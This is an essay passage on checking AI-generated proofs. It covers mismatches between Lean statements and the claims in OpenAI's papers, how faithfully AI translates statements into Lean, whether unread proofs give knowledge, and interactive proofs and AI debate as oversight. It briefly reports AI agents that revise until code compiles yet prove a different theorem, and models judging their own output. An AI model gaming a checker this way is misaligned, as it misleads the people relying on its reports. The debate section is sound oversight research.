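*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three things that announcements tend to merge: the proposition in the Lean code, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the publisher advertises. The Lean kernel checks only the proof of the proposition in the code.

In OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, some of the formal statements did not match what the papers claimed. The release contained 722 preprints about 372 problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours. None of the three had Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that did, and for around 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example,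 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. Buzzard's impression was that the company published while some of the formal work was incomplete.

The figure of 38 covers only cases where the main theorem is absent. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts write that many of the release's formal and informal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". By mid-November nobody had systematically checked the whole release against Buzzard's questions, though he had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail.

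On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that every smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the six accompanying manuscripts contain further claims, including that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim of infinitely many needs a separate check. OpenAI gave two arguments for the disproof, and Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that only one of them has a Lean proof. Morrison joked that without Lean "maybe it is nonsense!" about the other argument, which uses methods that Morrison helped to invent.

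Readers who compare code with claims can be wrong too. In August OpenAI released a 37,000-line Lean disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that two groups must be the same if they satisfy certain conditions and generate the same algebra. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes an objection that J. L. Nielsen published the next day. Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's groups fails the conditions, and that the code must therefore define either the group or the conditions differently from the accompanying text. The only assessment of this result in the Sienickis' audit, however, judged the construction sound. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a separate counterexample, so the conjecture is false whoever is right about the code. But Zhou's result concerns a pair of groups and OpenAI's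 concerns an infinite family, so Zhou's result cannot settle whether OpenAI's formal statement has the intended meaning.

The Sienickis also had to withdraw an objection that a condition in another of the August proofs looked reversed. The objection was reasonable for the formula as extracted from the PDF, but the extraction software had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

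### How often AI translation changes the meaning

AI systems now write many formal statements as well as the proofs. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how faithfully they translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for keeping the meaning. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and see Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 passed. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 the judges rejected had changed the meaning, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong.

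Lean's error messages helped the agent get more statements to compile, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of whether they kept the original meaning. An agent that keeps revising until the errors stop can end up with valid code for a different theorem.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of the translations from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of those it had produced itself without tools. The newer models produced 54 translations that compiled but were marked down, and a closer review found real errors in only four of these. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly checking its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had first tested the procedure against human verdicts. Some accepted translations may also be unfaithful, as about 4% were in the human audits of older systems.

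Research papers are harder, because they introduce definitions that Mathlib does not have. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 143 theorems from recent conference papers in theoretical computer science. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 11.2% at turning the theorems into Lean statements. When experts supplied the formal statements, it proved 28.7% of the theorems within eight attempts. On this test, stating a theorem was harder for the models than proving it.

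The 11.2% probably understates what the models can do. A translation counted only if a program could prove it logically equivalent to the experts' version, and the program may miss a proof that exists. A similar test by Zhang and colleagues certified only 62% of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent. Even so, the near-perfect results on textbook statements give little assurance about a theorem whose key terms are new.

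### Software, science and policy

Verified software has the same gap, because a proof about a program covers only the properties in its specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and even then it would not cover speed, memory use or whether the program leaks the data.

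Experts have missed subtler omissions. WPA2, long the standard protection for Wi-Fi, uses a "handshake" in which a device and a router agree on a key, and researchers had proved that the handshake was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, and then decrypt some of its traffic. The proof established that the key stays secret but did not model when the device installs it, so the attack did not contradict the proof. The same year, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

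In the sciences, the formal statement describes a model, and someone has to show separately that the model resembles the world. OpenAI has proved, with a Lean formalisation, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water is made of molecules. Once the flow changes sharply over distances close to the size of a molecule, the equations no longer describe it. The theorem is therefore about the equations and does not predict that real water will behave this way.

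Models used in policy can fail at much more ordinary scales. Suppose each person with a disease would infect R others if nobody were immune, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R(1 − p) others. The outbreak shrinks when this is below 1, so p must be above 1 − 1/R. For R = 2.5, the threshold is 60%. In 2020 Tom Britton, Frank Ball and Pieter Trapman let people in the model differ in age and in how many others they meet. The threshold for immunity acquired through infection fell to about 43%, because the most sociable people tend to catch the disease, and become immune, first. Lean could certify both calculations. An official choosing between them needs data on who meets whom, and deciding what the policy is for also requires value judgements.

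### Ways to catch a misstatement

One precaution is to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion among Lean users, recommended "challenge files" that state an open problem and leave its proof blank. Whoever claims a solution then has to prove that exact statement. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis played this role, since it existed well before Alpöge's proof and nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. A challenge file can still be wrong, and few theorems have one. Timothy Chow said in the same discussion that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to match a lesser-known result in a preprint with its Lean version.

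Authors can make this check easier by listing where the formal statements differ from the text. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that pairs the formalised statements with their Lean counterparts and records whether each is "as stated". Where the two differ, the paper explains how. For example, one formal definition requires at least seven connections at each point of a graph where the text requires five, which makes no difference because every graph in the paper has more. A referee can check a short list of differences instead of searching all the code for them.

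Once experts have carefully reviewed a library definition, such as Mathlib's definition of ζ, later authors can rely on it without repeating the review. But review is slow. In December 2025 Joseph Myers noted that Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures still depended on more than 4,000 lines of supporting code outside Mathlib, and AI systems can now write far more than that in a day. Avigad and colleagues recount that a team formalising a result on sphere packing in eight dimensions discarded AI-generated code because rewriting it was less work than cleaning it up.

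People can also test a definition by proving results that should follow from it. Mathlib's ζ has the expected zeros at −2, −4 and −6, and Loeffler and Stoll's project used its L-functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably fail these tests. Myers pointed out that it takes fewer such results to be confident that a definition is right than to make it convenient for serious proofs, so people can test a definition before developing a full theory.

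A particularly useful test is to give an example that meets a theorem's conditions. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no such primes exist, so it is worthless as a result. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a paper on the geometry of certain curved spaces, comes with about 240,000 lines of Lean that take several published results as assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the code contains no formal example of a space satisfying the geometric conditions. Such spaces are well known in ordinary mathematics, but a mistake in the formal conditions could have excluded all of them, and Lean would still accept the proof.

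Finally, someone can restate the claim in a different form. In 2020 a project described in DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization* stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean using the eta function, 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …. This sum converges wherever the real part of s is above 0, and where the real part is between 0 and 1 it has the same zeros as ζ. A statement restricted to that strip doesn't have to handle the trivial zeros or s = 1 separately. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias gave a version further from the original, showing that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that anyone who knows logarithms can read. It says that for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + eᴴ log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

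Restating a claim helps most when someone proves in Lean that the two statements are equivalent, because a mistake would then have to affect both in the same way. Two people working from different definitions are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two AI systems trained on much the same text are more likely to. Zhang and colleagues did not treat agreement between their two AI judges as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

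## Whether a checked proof that nobody understands gives knowledge

When several independent kernels accept a proof and readers agree that it proves the intended statement, the claim is very unlikely to be false. It is less clear whether anybody then knows the claim, or only knows that its proof passed a computer check. Philosophers have argued about this since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976.

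### Tymoczko and Burge on the four-colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, any flat map needs at most four colours for no two neighbouring regions to match. Appel and Haken argued, largely by hand, that the smallest map to break this rule would have to contain at least one of 1,834 particular arrangements of regions. A computer then ran for over a month and confirmed that none of them can occur in a smallest exception. So there are no exceptions, since one of them would have to be the smallest. Two years later Haken told a congress that the computer could have printed the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?", as Gamburd (2026) recalls in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*.

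In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical. Duede and Davey set out his reasoning in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Mathematicians believe the four-color theorem because of a computer's output, which supports the theorem only if carefully written programs reliably give true answers. People can learn that only from experience, so knowledge of the theorem is empirical and not a priori, meaning that it doesn't rest on reasoning alone.

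Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko about the theorem but saw nothing new in it, because they thought mathematics had always been empirical in some sense. Long human proofs give their view some support. The classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and a mathematician who cites it relies on the premise that carefully refereed papers are reliably right, which is much like Tymoczko's premise about computers. Tymoczko could answer that readers of a short proof never need such a premise, because they can recheck the steps themselves. But this answer separates short proofs from long ones and gives no reason to treat computer proofs differently from human ones.

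An empirical premise doesn't make a belief unreliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof of the four-colour theorem, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a flaw. When Ulrich Schmidt went through part of Appel and Haken's proof in 1981, he found a repairable mistake in the work that people had checked by hand.

Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, which begins with human memory. Someone halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma (a smaller result needed along the way) and carries on. Nobody adds "my memory is reliable" to the proof as a premise, or has to test their memory before doing mathematics. Burge explains that memory is a resource for reasoning, and that we are entitled to rely on such resources unless we have a reason to doubt them. The earlier reasoning supports the lemma, and memory only preserves that reasoning.

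Burge treats Appel and Haken's computer in the same way. Appel and Haken knew its procedure and could have said, at any moment, which arrangement it was examining and how. It did what they would have done with enough time and patience. Its output therefore gave them the same default entitlement as a memory, and the premise about reliable programs is no longer needed. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning. Engineers did have to test the computer first, but Duede and Davey think such tests only show that the machine can do our reasoning for us, and aren't part of the case for the theorem.

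The weak point is that the entitlement lasts only until someone has a reason for doubt. The bogus Collatz disproof that got past two kernels in July 2026 gave everyone such a reason. People restored confidence through empirical work, repairing the bugs and spending months looking for more. A follower of Burge can say that this work only removed an objection, and that the proof itself still supports the conclusion. That may be right about where the support comes from, but a mathematician who knew of the bug and nothing about the repairs would have been unwise to trust a proof because a kernel had accepted it. Calling the knowledge a priori therefore does not reduce the amount of testing it takes.

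### An opaque prover and a transparent checker

Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, we have good inductive evidence for the next claim, but the genius isn't doing our reasoning for us in a form we recognise. Duede and Davey liken AI models to the genius. They use the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing what procedure a system follows and seeing how its code carries it out. Appel and Haken's program was transparent in both ways, while a trained neural network is usually opaque in both.

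In one of Duede and Davey's examples, a neural network is trained to predict whether four colours are enough for a given graph, a diagram of points and lines that can represent a map. It has never made a mistake in testing. It now predicts that four colours are enough for all 1,834 graphs that the computer had to check in their simplified account of the four-colour theorem's proof. Duede and Davey regard this as strong evidence that falls short of mathematical knowledge.

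More than a label is at stake, because even a perfect test record could leave the theorem in doubt. Suppose the network judged 10,000 test graphs correctly. By a standard rule of thumb, n trials without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 3/n, which here is 0.03%. At that rate, the chance that all 1,834 verdicts are right is 0.9997¹⁸³⁴, or about 58%. That leaves about a 42% chance of at least one wrong verdict, which would be enough to leave the theorem unproved.

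An AI system can also produce something that people can check. In 2023 researchers used a language model to write programs that construct cap sets. In the case they tackled, a cap set is a collection of lists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The largest one they found had 512 lists, and the previous record was 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this, and so gain a priori knowledge without any insight into the model. But checking it by hand is harder than they suggest. Any two lists determine the third list that would complete a forbidden trio, so there are 512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816 pairs to try, which would take about nine working weeks at ten seconds a pair. Unless the pattern offers a shortcut, it makes more sense to use a computer.

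Duede and Davey's main proposal deals with proofs that are far too long to check by hand. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The AI system writes its proof as a series of small steps in a formal language.
2. A separate program checks each step as a person would, and people understand how that program works.
3. The program reports no errors. By Burge's argument, people are then entitled to accept, a priori, that a correct proof exists.
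4. If a correct proof of a statement exists, the statement is true.

People can thus know the statement a priori even if nobody understands how the system found the proof or could ever read it. The Riemann proof fits this description well. McBurnett quotes Alpöge's remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which sounds like someone working with Burge's genius. Once the Lean code existed, nobody had to follow Claude or trust it. If Claude had announced the result without code, its track record would have been the only evidence.

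The second step is the most open to challenge. Duede and Davey imagine a checker whose work we could describe inference by inference, saying for example that it is now on inference 15,435 and is confirming a use of modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". Lean's kernel instead works out the types of expressions, and it relies on an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers. Someone with the right training can learn how the kernel works, but most mathematicians never have. When they hear that a proof passed, they trust the people who know the program.

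Burge argued in 1993 that testimony can pass on a priori knowledge. Anyone who accepts this can extend the third step to everybody who hears the result from a competent source. Those who reject it should conclude that a few specialists know the Riemann hypothesis a priori and that everyone else knows it empirically, as they know the distance to the Sun.

A sceptic can object that passing a check never guarantees that a result is true, whether a computer or a person does the checking. A pass on a computer means little if the machine did not run the program correctly, and using a second program, or a proof about the first one, relies on a similar assumption. Human checking depends on attention and memory. A reader who misjudged one line in a million would misjudge 17 lines of Alpöge's code.

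The sceptic is right that no check gives complete certainty, but neither does a ten-line proof on a blackboard, and few people would conclude that nobody knows there are infinitely many primes. If knowledge requires true belief with excellent support, but not infallibility, then people have known since 21 November that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They have better grounds for it than for most theorems in journals, which a few referees have read once.

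### What is missing once the truth is secure

Until recently, the same piece of writing usually both established a theorem and explained it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, guidelines that researchers drew up in June 2026, describes proofs as conferring the highest degree of certainty "as well as imparting understanding", but a Lean file can provide the certainty without the understanding.

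Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this separation in a joint declaration. Tao published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. According to Gamburd, about ten thousand software agents produced that proof in 88 hours, and nobody was known to have read all 166 pages of the accompanying text.

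The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using these problems as benchmarks. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), a detailed summary in Chinese, explains why they think this does harm. Famous problems serve as landmarks because solving one has usually taken a new idea, which mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. Solving problems is therefore a proxy for understanding, and optimising the proxy may produce many true-or-false verdicts but few ideas. The medallists also criticise hurried announcements, made before anyone has extracted the new methods or credited earlier work. They argue that even a correct and original idea from an AI system needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it with the rest of the subject.

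De Toffoli and Duede make understanding part of the definition of proof. They value proofs because a reader can, in principle, check one without taking anybody's word for it. They argue that proofs have had to be both intelligible and shareable to justify belief in this way. The Riemann code is easy to share, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without relying on a mathematician's word, but the code is not intelligible.

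If Duede's paper with Davey is right, people can know a theorem from such code anyway. The two positions are compatible only if intelligibility matters for something besides justifying belief. The medallists give one such purpose, which is that mathematicians can apply an idea to the next problem, where a verdict alone is of little use. Alpöge, for example, expects his method to extend to a wider family of functions, and anyone who understood it could judge whether he is likely to be right.

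Tao calls the missing work "digestion". In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians last summer, quoted by McBurnett, he asked mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about exposition, refereeing and publication. He also wanted more "canonicalization", through which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". An anecdote from Gamburd shows what a digested proof is like. In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had made progress on a fluids problem with the help of AI, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

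Defenders of the AI results can reply that a true result is valuable even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume some version of the Riemann hypothesis, and those that assumed a version Alpöge proved now hold without the assumption. One concerns Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, which checks whether any of a series of smaller numbers, called bases, shows that a number n is composite. Eric Bach showed that if the generalised hypothesis is true, every odd composite n fails the test for some base up to 2(ln n)². Trying about 106,000 bases is therefore enough to determine whether a 100-digit number is prime. The gain is modest because mathematicians already had other ways to certify primes, but nobody had to understand the Riemann proof to get it.

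Others expect understanding to catch up. The medallists' declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that their objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards of understanding and proof have changed before, as when mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and he does not think that is necessarily a fault. His example is weaker than it looks, because a person wrote each part of the classification and could explain it to the others. Parts of the Riemann proof may have had no such person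 when it appeared, but his prediction is about what mathematicians can work out afterwards.

AI systems can also help explain proofs. One day after the Riemann proof was released, Rubinstein had a 164-page draft guide to it, written with three AI systems. But a written explanation is not necessarily as reliable as the code it explains. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. Anyone who worked through the 166-page written proof would therefore be studying an argument that Lean had not checked. Mathematicians have to test an explanation separately, by filling in its steps themselves or by matching each step to the code.

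### How far people now follow the Riemann proof

The outline of the argument is no longer a mystery. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map that links fourteen components of the proof to the Lean code, boils it down to three stages:

- Deep results from number theory show that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a ceiling. For primes up to x, the ceiling is only slightly higher than √x, and it holds over whole stretches of numbers, as far out as one likes.
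- If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, it would leave a trace in these sums that the ceiling rules out. There is therefore no such zero.
- Apart from the trivial zeros, the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½. As none lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left.

The second and third stages use well-understood methods. The difficult stage is the first, which involves chains of about √x theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another). When x is a trillion, a chain has about a million lifts.

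Luke Sernau's rewrite of 25 November cut the proof from 175,187 files to 794 in its compact edition, which all six kernels that come with Lean accepted. Alpöge had predicted that the argument would become much simpler, and he was soon right about its length. But Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is not necessarily easier to follow. Readers of either edition still have to work out the ideas from code.

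Rubinstein's 265-page guide is written in the style of classical number theory. The current version, dated 22 November, works through the simplest case in full. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and uses published theorems to prove the other estimates it needs. It assumes the thirteen unproved hypotheses in place of a proof of the main inequality, and lists what Rubinstein still has to write up.

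*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It gives a short derivation from an average of a sum over certain primes. Holtz samples the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and shows that these are enough to detect any zero to the right of the line. Holtz acknowledges in the abstract that the paper does not derive one of the arithmetic bounds on which the argument depends.

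These accounts stop at roughly the same place. People can follow how a bound on sums over primes leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has yet written out the bound itself in a form that a number theorist could read and check without the code. Such a gap would leave the theorem in doubt in an ordinary paper, but here the theorem is secure, and the code contains a complete argument for a bound of this kind. The remaining risk is that an explanation misdescribes the bound or takes a route that the code does not support.

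Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, discuss the proof. Experts thus had enough to lecture on within eleven days. But according to Torres's summary of his reaction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that distilling all the ideas would take years.

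### A proof that experts unpacked and one still under revision

Human experts took much less time to understand another AI proof. OpenAI's release of 6 October included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. In the full Riemann hypothesis, that number is ½. Experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", though mathematicians had long expected that it would need new concepts.

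Dunn was well placed to see this, because the proof relied partly on techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered. How soon people understand a proof may depend less on how important the theorem is than on whether somebody already knows most of the mathematics it uses. The full Riemann proof also builds on published work, but that work includes most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. No one person knows all of it, so several groups of specialists may have to explain their parts to one another.

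Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft is the opposite case, because experts can read it but have not been able to confirm it. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explained that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining the draft closely for months, had given extensive feedback, and found it "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before any announcement. Alpöge's release changed that plan, and the reports of problems soon followed.

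The latest account of the manuscript's status is a post on a personal blog, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated 23 November. It quotes Conrad as saying that the manuscript is "undergoing major revision", which must finish before experts can judge whether the method works. The draft therefore remains unproven, though nobody has shown that its approach is hopeless.

Months of expert reading gave weaker grounds for belief than a day of machine checking. But people can read Masullo's draft, so strangers could point to particular problems within hours, and Masullo can try to fix them. The generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions is true whether or not the draft is sound, so a repaired version would now be valuable mainly as an explanation. If the repair worked, mathematicians might learn why the hypothesis is true from Masullo before they learned it from Claude's proof.

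### Permanent or a delay

People's inability to understand the Riemann proof looks temporary. The code shrank to a fraction of its length within days, and readers could follow two of the three main stages within about two weeks. More importantly, the proof uses theories that people invented, so specialists have somewhere to start. The first stage could still remain hard to understand, and two weeks is too short to tell. The case for a lasting barrier to understanding would be much stronger if specialists had studied it for several years and still could not explain why the bound holds.

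A future AI system might not give people such a starting point. Gamburd describes a test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, in which a system with no access to human mathematics has to settle a conjecture of Ramanujan's that people proved using elaborate theories. Sarnak expects such systems to fail, but he says that if he is wrong, mathematicians could know that important statements are true without understanding why. Claude's success is not evidence against his prediction, because Claude had learned from the human literature. A system that passed his test, however, might produce proofs with no familiar parts.

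Gamburd has a simpler reason to expect unreadable proofs before long. AI companies train their systems on the result from a proof checker, which is the same for a clear proof and an impenetrable one, so nothing in the training favours clarity. This is a good explanation of why the first version of a proof might be a mess, but it is less useful for later versions, since people want shorter and clearer proofs and can set AI systems to work on them, as Sernau did. Some proofs remain hard to follow despite such work. In the half-century since Appel and Haken's proof, mathematicians have cut the 1,834 arrangements to 633, and a proof assistant has checked the whole argument, but nobody can yet verify the theorem without a computer. People understand the strategy, but they don't have an explanation of why every case works out that is short enough to hold in mind.

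The number of results may be a more lasting obstacle to understanding than the difficulty of any one of them. Experts needed about two weeks to unpack the quasi-Riemann proof, one of 377 results that OpenAI announced in October. At that rate, one group would need another 14 years to unpack the rest. Most of them probably deserve far less attention, and many groups can work at once. But if AI systems keep producing proofs faster than people can understand them, the number of theorems that are known but not understood will keep growing, even if people could eventually understand any one of them.

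## How a weaker judge can question a stronger reasoner

Experts may need weeks to unpack one AI proof, but testing an answer can take far less work than finding or understanding it. Suppose an AI system multiplies two matrices, A and B, which are tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product as a third table, C. Each of the million entries in the product is a sum of 1,000 smaller products, so recomputing it by the schoolbook method takes about a billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

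1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the resulting column. This gives the true product times r, although nobody has computed the true product.
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two columns.

Multiplying a table by a column takes a million multiplications, so one test takes about three million.

If C is right, the columns always match. Suppose instead that C has an error in row 5, column 8. The eighth coin toss determines whether this error affects the fifth number in the column. Whatever the other tosses were, at most one of the two results of the eighth toss can make the fifth numbers match, so a wrong C passes a test at most half the time. Its chance of passing 20 tests, each with new tosses, is below one in a million. Together, these tests take about 6% of the work of recomputing the product.

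The 20 tests pass every correct product and fewer than one in a million wrong ones, so their likelihood ratio is above a million. This holds even if somebody designed the wrong answer to pass, as long as they couldn't predict the tosses. Failed attempts don't help them, because the next test uses new tosses.

### Proof by questioning

Freivalds's test needs nothing from the claimant except the answer. Other claims can be tested through a conversation. Take two diagrams, each made of 20 numbered points with lines between some of them. The diagrams are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. Anyone who knows such a renumbering can prove this by showing it. It is harder to prove that none exists, because there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to renumber 20 points. A powerful but untrusted prover can still convince a much weaker verifier:

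1. The verifier secretly picks one of the diagrams by a coin toss, renumbers its points at random, and shows the result to the prover.
2. The prover has to name the diagram it came from.
3. They repeat this 20 times.

If the diagrams differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the renumbered copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. Similarly, someone in a blind tasting who can always name the cola in an unmarked cup shows a host who can't tell the two brands apart that they taste different.

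Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such interactive proofs in 1985. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, established exactly how much they can prove. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, is that a weak verifier who can ask questions and toss coins can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve, however slowly, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists think this class is much larger than the class of problems whose answers come with a short written certificate. The prover, however, may need an astronomical amount of computing power.

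The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 shows that anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it in a moderately longer form that a checker can test by reading only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes, and any attempt to prove a false statement fails at least half the time. The number of bits stays the same whether the original has a hundred lines or 17 million. This works because the rewriting spreads any error through the whole text, whereas spot checks on an ordinary proof would usually miss a single bad line.

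A zero-knowledge proof goes further and convinces the verifier without revealing why the claim is true. Suppose a prover claims to have coloured a map with 100 borders in three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. In each round, the prover randomly swaps the colours (all the reds might become blue) and covers every region. The verifier picks one border at random, and the prover uncovers the regions on either side, which must have different colours. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border must fail this check, so each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the prover. After 1,400 rounds, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected. The verifier has seen only pairs of different, randomly chosen colours, which it could have generated without the prover's help.

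On a computer, encryption replaces the covers. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that if secure encryption exists, the method works for every claim with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. In principle, a company could prove that it has a Lean proof of a theorem without showing anybody any of it. Outsiders would have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but they couldn't learn from the proof.

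### Debate between two AI systems

All of these methods need a claim precise enough for a computer to work with. Nobody has written a rule that turns "this drug is safe" or "this merger will harm consumers" into a form that Freivalds's test can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for claims in ordinary language. Two AI models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The models train on these verdicts, and a win for one counts as a loss for the other. The method is meant to make each model look for flaws in the other's case that the person would have missed.

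A question about prime numbers shows how a judge with little knowledge can settle a large dispute. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 173. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her figures add up to 173, at least one must be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes below a trillion, the judge would need to check about 40 sums and test one number.

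Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same class as in Shamir's theorem. In a small experiment, their judge was a program that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose the pixels.

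The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks only that step. For a computation of about a million simple logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 for the pointer and three for the step.

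These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The judge must answer the last small question correctly, and the honest debater must be able to find the flaw. Bob could correct Alice's count of primes only because he knew the right count for every range. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They describe the mathematical results as analogies, since people do not judge arguments as reliably as an algorithm checks a calculation.

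### Flaws that neither side can find

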